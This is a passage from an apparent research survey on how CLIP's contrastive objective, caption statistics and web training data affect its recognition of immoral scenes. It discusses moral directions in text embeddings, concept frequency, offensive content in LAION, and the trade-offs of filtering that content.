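CLIP's loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these real ones. The model gets its probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum, so they are correct if the score is

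$$\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}=\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

Adding the same amount to all of a picture's scores doesn't change the loss from pictures to captions. Likewise, adding the same amount to all of a caption's scores doesn't change the loss from captions to pictures. Only adding a single constant to the whole table leaves both losses unchanged. Up to that constant, the ideal score is the pointwise mutual information of the picture and the caption, a result that *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier work.

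An invented case shows what the score measures. Suppose that captions consist of single words, and that we know how often each word accompanies pictures in general and pictures of raised fists:

| Word | All captions | Captions of raised fists | Ratio | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| protest | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10 | 200 | 5.3 |
| attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 | 3.9 |
| people | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 | 0.7 |
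| immoral | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| picnic | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | −3.0 |

"People" appears in captions of raised fists four times as often as "attack", but it scores much lower because it is common in other captions too. The picture's embedding has to end up closer to "attack" than to "picnic" because people caption fists and picnics differently. "Immoral" scores 0 because the people in this example use it no more often for fists than for anything else.

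### What cosine similarity can represent

CLIP's scores are cosine similarities multiplied by a scale factor of at most 100. At that maximum, the score difference of 3.2 between "attack" and "people" corresponds to a cosine difference of only 0.032, so the narrow range of the cosine isn't a serious problem.

The number of dimensions is more of a constraint. Suppose each embedding were a single number, and the score for a picture and a caption were the product of their numbers. Every picture with a positive number would then match best with the caption that has the largest number, and every picture with a negative number with the caption that has the smallest, so no other caption could ever be the best match.

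More dimensions loosen this constraint but don't remove it. Uesaka and colleagues show that embeddings with $d$ numbers can exactly reproduce a table of ideal scores only if the table has at most $d+1$ independent rows. With 512 numbers, the limit is 513 independent rows, and a large collection of web pictures surely needs more.

*A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) analyses the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. It breaks the dependence between pictures and captions into separate patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest, and an embedding with $d$ numbers can hold the $d$ strongest. If CLIP behaves roughly like this, a moral distinction survives when it makes a large difference to captions across the whole collection. CLIP would then probably keep the distinction between a riot and a street party but probably lose the one between a gift and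 a bribe.

The constraint seems to hurt performance only slightly on ordinary recognition tasks. Uesaka and colleagues replaced each embedding with a weighted set of vectors, which can approximate the ideal score as closely as one likes. Linear classifiers trained on the new embeddings averaged 69.0% over 13 datasets, compared with 67.0% for a CLIP model trained on the same roughly 3 million pairs. With 12 million pairs, the averages were 79.1% and 77.9%.

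*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) is more pessimistic. It sets out conditions that an ideal embedding space should meet and argues that cosine similarity cannot meet them. In its opening examples, CLIP scores the wrong caption higher in five of six pairs. It proposes keeping CLIP's pretrained encoders but comparing every word with every patch of the picture, then passing the resulting map to a small network.

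### Shared factors

The ideal score describes individual picture-caption pairs, while *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) examines the hidden factors behind each pair, such as which object is present and where it stands. Some factors determine both the picture and the text, some reach the text in an altered form, and others affect only one of the two.

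Encoders that minimise an idealised contrastive loss provably recover the factors common to picture and text, and nothing else. One could calculate these factors, as a group, from the embedding, but its individual numbers need not correspond to individual factors. The proof assumes unlimited data, factors that vary continuously, and an embedding with exactly as many numbers as there are shared factors.

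Daunhawer and colleagues then tested this on computer-rendered scenes, each with one object under a coloured spotlight. The accompanying text always gave the object's shape and position. It also named the object's colour, but from a randomly chosen palette, so the same colour could have different names. After training two encoders on these pairs, they tried to predict each factor from the embeddings:

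- Shape and position were easy to predict once the embedding had at least three or four numbers.
- The object's colour was partly predictable in larger embeddings.
- The object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour were mostly gone, however large the embedding was.

The last group matters most here. Changing the background colour alters a large part of the picture, but the encoder mostly discarded that change because the text never mentioned it.

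Contrary to the theory, the text embeddings retained some information about which of five phrasings a sentence used, even though phrasing had no effect on the picture. The phrasing could be predicted from the embeddings with 48–80% accuracy, compared with 20% by guessing. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete rather than continuous. Much of what real captions mention is also discrete. It is therefore safer to conclude only that training does not require the encoders to keep what captions leave out, since some of that information may remain.

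*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to captions that omit facts or get them wrong. Under similar assumptions, the best encoders depend only on factors that captions state reliably. More data doesn't change this if people keep writing captions the same way.

However, a factor that captions omit can remain predictable if it is correlated with one they mention. In another set of rendered scenes, Cai and colleagues found that when captions gave only the object's shape, only shape could be predicted from the image embeddings. When the captions also gave the object's horizontal position, its colour became partly predictable, although no caption mentioned colour. The program that generated the scenes made colour depend on position.

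Moral content could get into CLIP's embeddings in the same way. Knives, riots and nurses are all correlated with how people rate a photograph, so a probe can predict moral ratings if the training captions mention such things, even if none of the captions contained a moral judgement. The probe would then depend on the correlation, and it should fail on photographs where a cook is using the knife.

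### Captions that mention a wrong only sometimes

Real captions are less consistent than those in rendered scenes, and many people who photograph a fight will mention it while others won't. Mehta and Harchaoui's theory covers this case. They treat zero-shot classification as an indirect route from the picture to its likely captions, and from there to the label:

$$\eta(x)=\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,g(t)$$

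Here $g(t)$ is the probability of the label given the caption. Suppose that 100 photographs show a town centre at night and 40 of them show a fight. Some of the fight photographs have the caption "a fight outside a bar", and all the other photographs have "Friday night in town". If 30 of the 40 fights have the explicit caption, "Friday night in town" belongs to 10 fights and 60 peaceful scenes, so it gives a probability of 10/70, or 0.14. A photograph of a fight then gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.14, or about 0.79. These are the estimates for different levels of mention:

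| Fights with the explicit caption | Estimate for a fight | Estimate for a peaceful scene |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 2 of 40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Fights still rank above peaceful scenes when only one in twenty has an explicit caption, so a distinction can survive incomplete captions. But a difference of 0.03 is small enough that training errors could outweigh it.

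Mehta and Harchaoui prove that three quantities bound the error of the indirect route. *Residual dependence* measures how much the picture still reveals about the label once we know the caption, and it causes all the error in the table. *Prompt bias* arises when the phrases a researcher writes for each class relate to the labels differently from how real captions do. *Estimation error* comes from having a limited number of training pairs and phrases.

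A simulation varied the amount of residual dependence. As this dependence fell towards zero, a model trained with CLIP's objective came close to the accuracy of the best possible classifier with direct access to the labels.

Mehta and Harchaoui studied prompt bias using ImageNet photographs that still had their original Flickr captions. They averaged the embeddings of real captions from each class, whereas the usual method inserts the class name into templates such as "a photo of a …". Averaging about ten captions per class worked better than the 18 standard templates, and averaging about 100 raised one model's accuracy by almost 15 percentage points on one set of 50 classes.

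Prompt bias is probably worse for moral labels, because few people would caption a photograph of an assault "This image is about something negative" the way they caption a dog "a photo of a dog". An obvious thing to try would be averaging the captions people wrote for photographs of wrongdoing. The success of soft prompts on SMID suggests that written labels fail largely because of their wording or the cut-off, not because the image embeddings lack the information.

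Uesaka and colleagues prove that a linear classifier built from averaged text embeddings is close to the best classifier of any kind if the model reaches the ideal score and two other conditions hold. The probability of getting a caption from a class's set must be proportional to the probability of the class, and the choice of caption within that set must not depend on the picture. They consider both conditions roughly true for templates about dogs and cats. The first looks doubtful for moral classes, because people write about some wrongs much more often than others.

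### Reporting bias

People tend not to write down what is obvious. Someone who posts a picture of bananas seldom mentions that they are yellow, but might mention the color if they were blue. Linguists call the resulting mismatch between text and the world *reporting bias*.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studies this bias in the data behind image-text models. It uses linguistics and cognitive science to predict which types of information people will leave out of captions, then checks public collections for them. The predicted types are scarce, and both contrastive and generative models do poorly on reasoning that needs them. The paper's conclusion about scale agrees with Cai and colleagues' theory, in which adding more captions of the same kind does not fill the gaps. Changing the instructions given to annotators looks more promising, because they supply the missing information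 when asked.

People writing captions are more likely to mention a wrong than the absence of one, because wrongs are usually departures from what people expect. The caption of a news photograph of a robbery will probably include the word "robbery", but nobody captions an ordinary street scene to note that no one is being robbed. This reporting bias should help CLIP recognise wrongs that people photograph and name.

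Captions tend to name an act without judging it. Someone who writes "masked man robs shop" does not need to add that robbing shops is wrong, because readers already know this. As a result, CLIP gets little direct evidence that robbery, arson and cruelty to animals have anything in common.

Explicit judgements appear to be rare in web captions. Cai and colleagues counted how many captions in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web image-text pairs, mention each of 146 concepts in 15 groups. The average colour appears in 2.16% of captions and the average object in 1.63%. The average concept in a group of stereotypes, such as "gangster look", appears in 0.0003%, which would be about 1,200 captions. Captions also rarely mention a group of moral terms that includes "evil", "criminal", "immoral", "corrupt" and "hero".

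Cai and colleagues then collected up to 200 Flickr photographs per concept and had two OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M choose between the concepts in each group. The models did worse on the moral terms than on animals or objects. This fits the theory, but they call the comparison descriptive because the groups also differ in visual difficulty and in how well the concept names work as labels. The difficulty must be considerable, since a photograph that someone tagged "cheater" may show an ordinary face, and the alternatives include "deserving" and "cold-hearted", which could fit that face equally well. So the result is weak evidence about scenes where someone is visibly doing something wrong.

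### A moral direction in text embeddings

Even if captions rarely state moral judgements, a model might still learn norms from which words appear together. "Murder" often occurs near "guilty" and "prison", and "help" near "thank". The best-known evidence that such patterns reflect norms comes from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, started with 54 verbs, some positive (such as "smile"), some negative ("murder") and some neutral ("go"). They put each verb into ten question templates, including "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and averaged the embeddings of the ten questions. The embeddings came from SBERT, a version of BERT adapted so that sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

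They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Suppose "murder" and "steal" have the two-number embeddings (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), while "help" and "greet" have (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first number accounts for 90% of the variance, so the first component lies along it and separates the good verbs from the bad ones. The analysis uses no moral labels. To score a new phrase with embedding $u$, one projects it onto the unit vector $m$ of the first component:

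$$\text{score}(u)=u\cdot m$$

In SBERT, the first component explained 25.6% of the variance among the verbs. Schramowski and colleagues compared its scores with yes-or-no answers to more than 100 questions about actions, from 29 students in Germany and 234 online participants in ten countries. The correlation was 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group, so the direction accounts for about 60% of the variation in people's answers. Here are some individual scores, scaled so that "killing people" gets −1:

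| Action | SBERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The scores for killing time and killing people show that the method doesn't judge a phrase by its verb alone. But it rates eating meat as nearly as bad as stealing money, and helping old people as only slightly better than neutral.

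A further test used 966 pairs of ETHICS scenarios that differed slightly in wording, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. Without any training on ETHICS, the direction ranked the more acceptable scenario higher in 84% of pairs. This is good evidence because the two scenarios in a pair share much of their vocabulary. However, comparing two scenarios is easier than judging one alone because it needs no cut-off.

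However, this result depends partly on the choice of verbs and sentence encoder. Schramowski and colleagues picked most of the verbs because an earlier method had rated them as especially positive or negative. When they used random verbs instead, the first component explained 14.7% of the variance on average, and its correlation with people's answers was moderate at best. When they used the Universal Sentence Encoder instead of SBERT, they found no single clear direction. SBERT's embeddings therefore contain a good deal of information about norms, but a researcher must already know roughly which verbs are good and bad to find it this way.

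The direction also responds to hostile language. When Schramowski and colleagues used it to block low-scoring continuations from the older text generator GPT-2, the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic completion fell from 29% to 7%. "Toxic" here means rude or disrespectful, which overlaps with "immoral" but isn't the same.

### Fairness and the other foundations

Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, reports a similar finding for fairness, using sentence embeddings based on GPT-3.5. The fairness dimension is the sum of five differences between the embeddings of opposite phrases, such as "it was beneficial" minus "it was harmful". Fitz projected fair and unfair sentences onto this dimension, divided it into overlapping intervals, and clustered the full embeddings within each interval. Linking clusters that shared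 sentences produced a graph with a fair part and an unfair part, connected by at most one cluster of ambiguous sentences.

Fitz takes this separation as a sign that the model developed a moral dimension in training. The graph only weakly supports that, because the method sorts sentences by the handmade fairness score before it clusters them. Two sentences with very different scores can never share a cluster, and a set of clearly fair and clearly unfair sentences has few in between to link the two sides. Repeating the procedure with random directions would show how much of the separation comes from the method. The projection also roughly matches human labels when Fitz colours the same graph by each, which is better evidence, but Fitz gives no figure for the agreement.

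A single axis from good to bad is also much less than a set of distinct moral concerns. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, tested whether sentence embeddings separate the good and bad poles of the five moral foundations. They compared three versions of a sentence encoder called SimCSE: the public model, one trained further on tweets without moral labels, and one trained further on the same tweets with labels. They then sorted the words of a moral dictionary into ten clusters by their embeddings and measured purity, the share of words that belong to the commonest category in their cluster:

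| Version of SimCSE | Purity with ten clusters | Number of clusters with the best separation |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 0.56 | 2 |
| Further training without labels | 0.45 | 15 |
| Further training with moral labels | 0.71 | 9 |

The three researchers conclude that training without labels is not enough to capture several distinct moral concerns. They also connect the finding that two clusters fit the public model best with Schramowski and colleagues' division into dos and don'ts. That connection is plausible, but the purity scores don't show whether one cluster holds the good words and the other the bad ones.

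A purity of 0.56 over ten categories also suggests that the public model already partly separates the foundations. Like the retrieval test on which CLIP did badly, clustering can miss information that a probe would find. The study therefore shows only that clustering without labels doesn't separate the foundations clearly, not that the information is missing.

Some associations in the tweets also come from particular events. For instance, the labelled model placed care close to purity, and the word "god" was common in tweets about both, many of them from relief efforts after Hurricane Sandy. Embeddings learned from co-occurrence inevitably mix moral concerns with the topics people were discussing when they raised those concerns.

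### From sentences to pictures

None of these text studies tested CLIP, whose text encoder was trained very differently. BERT learned from whole books, in which people argue, regret and blame one another. CLIP's encoder learned only by matching short texts to the pictures they appeared with. A moral direction in SBERT shows that ordinary text contains enough information to recover some norms, but it doesn't show that captions do.

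The training objective also affects which words get similar embeddings. In BERT, "bribery" and "assault" can become similar because writers condemn both. In CLIP, two captions become similar if they fit similar pictures, and a bribe looks more like a business lunch than an assault. We should therefore expect CLIP to group wrongs that share visible signs such as weapons, injuries and police, and to do less well with wrongs that look like ordinary life. Consistent with this, classifiers trained on text transferred fairly well to photographs of violence. But this is only one example, and the transfer may also have worked because violence is what written scenarios describe most plainly.

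Applying Schramowski and colleagues' method to CLIP's own text encoder would be a more direct test. A researcher could embed the same 54 verbs, find the first principal component, and check how well it ranks the SMID photographs after centring. A high correlation with the moral ratings would mean that CLIP had learned, from captions alone, a general direction from good to bad that also applies to pictures. If the direction ranked sentences well but photographs badly, the norms would be present in the text embeddings but have little effect on the image embeddings.

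## Which properties of the web data matter

CLIP's web data differ from older image collections in several ways that could help with moral judgement. They cover a much wider range of subjects, they include violent and offensive pictures, and they have captions in ordinary language instead of labels from a fixed list of classes. The data are also very uneven, with millions of pictures of some things and hardly any of others.

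### One network, three kinds of pretraining

The Q16 study comes closest to a direct test. Schramowski and colleagues compared ResNet50 networks with different pretraining and measured how accurately each separated SMID's bad photographs from its good ones. ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k are the smaller and larger versions of ImageNet.

| Pretraining data | Images | Supervision | Linear probe | Fine-tuning | Soft prompts |
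|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.2 million | 1,000 classes | 78.4% | 80.8% | – |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 21,841 classes | 82.1% | 85.0% | – |
| CLIP's web data | 400 million | Captions | – | – | 90.6% |

The web data give the best results, but the table has empty cells. No column has results for all three kinds of pretraining, so the method of getting a judgement changed along with the data. This is probably the least serious problem with the comparison, because a soft prompt has nearly the same form as a linear probe, and fine-tuning should favour the ImageNet networks by letting every weight adjust.

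Any of the other differences between ImageNet-21k and CLIP could explain the gain. The number of images grew almost thirtyfold, captions replaced classes, and the training task changed from classification to matching images with captions. The improvement from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k also has several possible causes. ImageNet-21k has 12 times as many images and 22 times as many classes, and Schramowski and Kersting mention a new training scheme for it, which may account for some of the improvement.

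Changing the network improved accuracy about as much as moving to the larger ImageNet did. On the same web data, replacing ResNet50 with ViT-B/32 raised accuracy by 3.9 points, from 90.6% to 94.5%. Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k raised the linear probe's accuracy by 3.7 points.

Calling every photograph bad gives 57%. The network with the lowest score in the table learned only to sort pictures of objects and animals into 1,000 classes, yet it gets more than halfway from 57% to CLIP's 90.6%. Learning that part of the signal therefore doesn't require captions or the web's range of subjects. It may require pictures of some unpleasant objects, though, which ImageNet-1k includes. Q16 flagged 783 pictures in the class "guillotine" and 725 in the class "revolver".

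Like the ResNet50 comparison, Park and colleagues' comparison of CLIP with ALIGN does not isolate the effect of the data, because the two models also have different encoders. A controlled study would train several CLIP models from scratch, change one property of the data at a time, and fit the same linear probe to SMID for each model. No such study seems to have been published. Researchers have run controlled experiments for other tasks, mostly object recognition, but these provide only indirect evidence about moral judgement.

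### Breadth and ordinary language

The effects of breadth and captions are hard to separate because captions make a broad collection cheap. Nobody has to invent a list of classes or pay people to apply it. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* by training models on the same pictures with and without captions.

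They wanted to explain CLIP's robustness, meaning that it loses less accuracy than older classifiers when the test pictures change, for example from photographs to sketches. Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on the changed pictures, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. If $\beta$ is the accuracy on the changed pictures that we would expect from an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

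$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test. A model with 75% on the original should get about 63% on the new one. CLIP loses only about 6 points, so at the same starting accuracy it would get about 69%. That 6-point advantage over the expected score is its effective robustness.

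Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained a small CLIP model on the pictures with this text, and a classifier on the same pictures with their class labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder made the small CLIP model more accurate but no more robust.

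In a second experiment, which used almost 15 million Flickr pictures, Fang and colleagues started with an image encoder that had learned without text, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the changed test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training pictures, and that captions help mainly by making it possible to collect such pictures.

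Ordinary language even lowered accuracy in their experiments. With the full Flickr text, the small CLIP model classified 31.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced the text with phrases like "A photo of a payphone", accuracy rose to 50.5%, slightly above the 48.7% of the classifier trained on labels. The Flickr title of one payphone picture, for example, was "A Phone Call at Night", which does little to identify the object.

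This result may not carry over to moral content. The test measures only how well a model recognises object classes, so class labels contain everything the model needs to pass it, and any other words are a distraction. Moral judgement often depends on what those other words describe. For example, photos of a wedding and a funeral might both have the label "church", but their captions would show which was which.

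*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) compares CLIP with models trained on the same web images without captions, and tests both on answering questions about images. The models without captions improved faster as model size and data grew, and matched CLIP on a wide range of tests. If the same holds for moral content, a linear probe on a large enough image-only model could do as well on SMID as one on CLIP. Methods that use written labels or classifiers trained on text would still need a model trained with captions, because both depend on a text encoder.

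Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, give language a somewhat larger role. They trained small CLIP models on different mixtures of photographs, clip art, paintings and other styles, then asked them to name objects in sketches:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and several other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
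| The same, plus sketches of objects that are not in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Diverse training data clearly helps, but it cannot replace examples of the target itself. Classifiers trained on labels also gained from diversity, but CLIP outperformed them throughout. Kempf and colleagues think its richer captions may be the reason.

The third row is odd because adding sketches made the model slightly worse. The objects in those sketches were still among the possible answers, and the model may have learned that any sketch must show one of them. With sketches of objects that weren't possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Moral content could produce a similar shortcut. If most web pictures of police officers showed arrests, CLIP might place a picture of an officer helping a lost child too close to pictures of arrests.

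Both studies varied the pictures' style or source more than their subject. A wider range of styles would probably help more with AI-generated paintings, where Q16 made more mistakes, than with SMID, which contains only photographs. No one has yet tested whether a wider range of human situations improves moral judgement.

### How often a concept occurs

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five collections of image-text pairs. A pair counted only if the caption contained the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

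For CLIP, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency $f$:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

Suppose that $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 10 percentage points. A model's accuracy is then 30% on a concept with 1,000 training pictures, 40% on one with 10,000, and 50% on one with 100,000. The first improvement takes 9,000 more pictures, and the second takes 90,000. These values of $a$ and $b$ are invented, but Udandarao and colleagues found across models and collections that each equal gain in accuracy takes more data than the last.

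A correlation like this could have other causes, and the study checked two. The trend held after the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test pictures were removed. It also held in models trained entirely on AI-generated pictures and captions, whose mix of concepts differs from the web's.

Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every collection. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Rarity may not be the only reason, because the test includes animals that most people couldn't name, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird.

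If the trend holds for moral content, written labels such as "immoral" should give poor results because they are rare in web captions. A probe should do better because it can rely on much more common things, such as guns and hugs.

Most pictures show several things at once, so the frequency of combinations might matter too. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on pictures whose objects had all occurred in training, but never all together. CLIP found the right picture for a caption about as often as it did for familiar combinations. They could predict its success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies. If knives occur in 1,000,000 training pictures and handcuffs in 10,000, this mean is

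$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000\times 10{,}000}=100{,}000$$

With a geometric mean, making either object ten times as common helps equally, but it takes far fewer added pictures to do this for the rarer object.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. It also uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), but between two words instead of between a picture and a caption. Here, PMI measures how much more often the words share a caption than chance would predict. If "child" occurs in 1 caption in 100 and "cigarette" in 1 in 10,000, chance would put them together in 1 caption in a million. If they actually share only 1 in 10 million, the ratio is 0.1 and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is −2.3.

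Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures that each paired an ImageNet object with something else, and asked a CLIP model to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. In the largest of four models, the difference was still 13.4 points. Pasting a small picture of something unlikely to appear with the main object into real photographs also lowered accuracy by up to 10 points.

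The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs with combinations of objects that were new to the model but plausible, and a caption that named the objects helped CLIP find the picture. Qu and Xie's pictures include much stranger pairs, and the second object competes with the one CLIP has to name.

Immoral scenes often combine things that rarely appear together, such as a child and a cigarette. If Qu and Xie's result extends to these scenes, CLIP is more likely to miss one of the two things that make the picture disturbing, even if it easily recognises each one in other pictures. This is a guess, because Qu and Xie tested object names, and Wiedemer and colleagues left out actions and abstract concepts, which are hard to label.

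*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) rebalances the training data. It groups pictures by their image embeddings, then uses fewer pictures of common concepts and repeats those of rare ones. This could help with rare kinds of wrongdoing that look distinctive, but probably not with those that look like everyday scenes.

### Offensive material in web collections

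OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, so audits have focused on LAION's public collections. Birhane and Prabhu (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found rape, pornography, racist slurs and malign stereotypes in LAION-400M's images and captions.

In a later audit, *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on samples of captions from LAION-400M and from LAION-2B-en, a larger collection of English image-text pairs. The classifier flagged 0.298% of the first sample and 0.344% of the second, which would be about 1.2 million and 8 million captions in the full collections. They conclude that hateful content grows with scale, but also note that LAION had relaxed its filter for how well captions match pictures, lowering the minimum cosine similarity from 0.3 to 0.28.

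The difference between the two collections is statistically clear, but the absolute rates are less certain. They are so low that if the classifier wrongly flagged one caption in a thousand, those errors would make up about a third of all flagged captions.

LAION's own safety filter uses only the pictures. Among the pictures it marks as unsafe, the classifier labels 6.25% of captions hateful, compared with 0.24% among the rest. With the overall rate of 0.344%, these figures imply that the filter marks under 2% of pictures and leaves roughly 70% of the hateful captions in place. Birhane and colleagues found extremely abusive captions about women paired with inoffensive pictures.

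Offensive material can help or harm a model's moral judgement, depending on how the caption relates to the image. An accurate caption for a photograph of an assault helps CLIP connect the scene with words such as "attack". But if an ordinary portrait has an abusive caption, CLIP learns to place the portrait's embedding closer to that of the abuse, which makes the embeddings worse for moral judgement.

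Some indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI's data also contained sexual material. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes images made by adjusting pixels until CLIP matched them to a given text. For one actress's name, Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 94 of 100 such images. But the checker relies on CLIP embeddings, so it may have reacted to patterns that only CLIP associates with sexual content.

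### The filtering dilemma

Filtering removes harmful pictures, but it may also remove the examples from which a model learns to recognise harm. The best evidence comes from language models. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. To improve identification, the paper recommends an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic text and keeps the rest.

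*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a similar effect inside the models. Adding posts from the forum 4chan to clean training text made it easier to detect toxicity by probing the model's internal representations. The model also produced more toxic text, but when the researchers steered it away from toxicity, it produced less than models trained on clean text. The benefit held only up to a certain share of toxic data.

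For images, the closest experiment measured generation instead of recognition. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 90% of them designed to elicit unsafe images. With no unsafe pictures in the training data, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. This rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, and to 26.4% when 9.6% were. On harmless prompts, the share of unsafe output stayed at about 1%.

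The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 8 million and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. Udandarao and colleagues' counts can't be used to separate the effects of number and proportion within a single collection, because a concept with more pictures also has a larger share.

The 16.6% figure is the most relevant to recognition. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. They think the generator builds harmful scenes by combining harmless parts. If so, harmless pictures contain much of what a model needs to represent harm, and filtering might reduce recognition less than it does in language models. However, the generator's text encoder was pretrained separately and could have supplied some of the missing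 knowledge.

The relation between frequency and accuracy allows a rough guess at how much filtering would lower accuracy. With the invented slope of 10 points per tenfold change in frequency, removing 90% of violent pictures would lower accuracy on violent concepts by 10 points, and removing 99% would lower it by 20. The real loss could be larger because filters tend to remove the clearest examples, or smaller because a probe can also rely on weapons and injuries in the pictures that remain.

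Current filters are fairly broad. *MONET* (2026), a collection of 118.6 million pairs after safety filtering, kept only the LAION pictures that had passed an earlier safety review, then removed any picture that at least one of three detectors flagged. These steps cut the collection by 2.1%. *MONET* accepted some false alarms in order to miss fewer harmful pictures, but those false alarms may affect some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that filters for harmful text also reduce the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

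Some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, must be removed regardless of the effect on recognition. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) considers removing every picture of a person, because image generators can produce abuse images from harmless pictures of children. This would be drastic for moral judgement, since most of SMID's photographs show people.

Safety classifiers themselves depend on unfiltered collections. *SafeVision* (2025) trained its image classifier on unsafe pictures found by searching LAION-400M, keeping those that four generative vision-language models all agreed on. The search would have found far fewer such pictures if LAION-400M had been thoroughly cleaned.

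Another option is to train on everything and remove harmful concepts afterwards. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP to break the links between unsafe words and unsafe pictures. According to *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), this lowered accuracy on ordinary zero-shot classification by 22%. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead keeps unsafe content in a separate region of the embedding space. The paper reports better recognition of unsafe content, and its model can also serve as a classifier for it.

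For moral judgement, keeping harmful content in the training data seems the better choice, because a model that only returns embeddings can't produce harmful pictures. But image generators often reuse these models' text encoders. When Friedrich and colleagues replaced their generator's text encoder with Safe-CLIP's, its unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 9.6%, so the encoder best at recognising harm may be a poor choice for a generator.

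## Whether the signal is morality or pleasantness

Most of the photographs that these methods recognise as immoral are also unpleasant to look at. A classifier could separate a beating from a birthday party by detecting only valence (how pleasant or unpleasant each scene is), and it would do well on any test set in which nearly everything unpleasant is also wrong.

### How far valence alone could go

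For SMID, Crone and colleagues had people rate every photograph for both morality and valence, with valence running from "unpleasant or negative" to "pleasant or positive". The same people gave both ratings, finishing one scale for a whole batch before starting the next. Using the same raters may have pushed the two ratings closer together, since someone who has just marked a photograph as very unpleasant may be quicker to call it immoral. Crone and colleagues planned to add more photographs that are emotionally loaded but morally neutral so that researchers could contrast emotional and moral content, presumably because the original set has too few.

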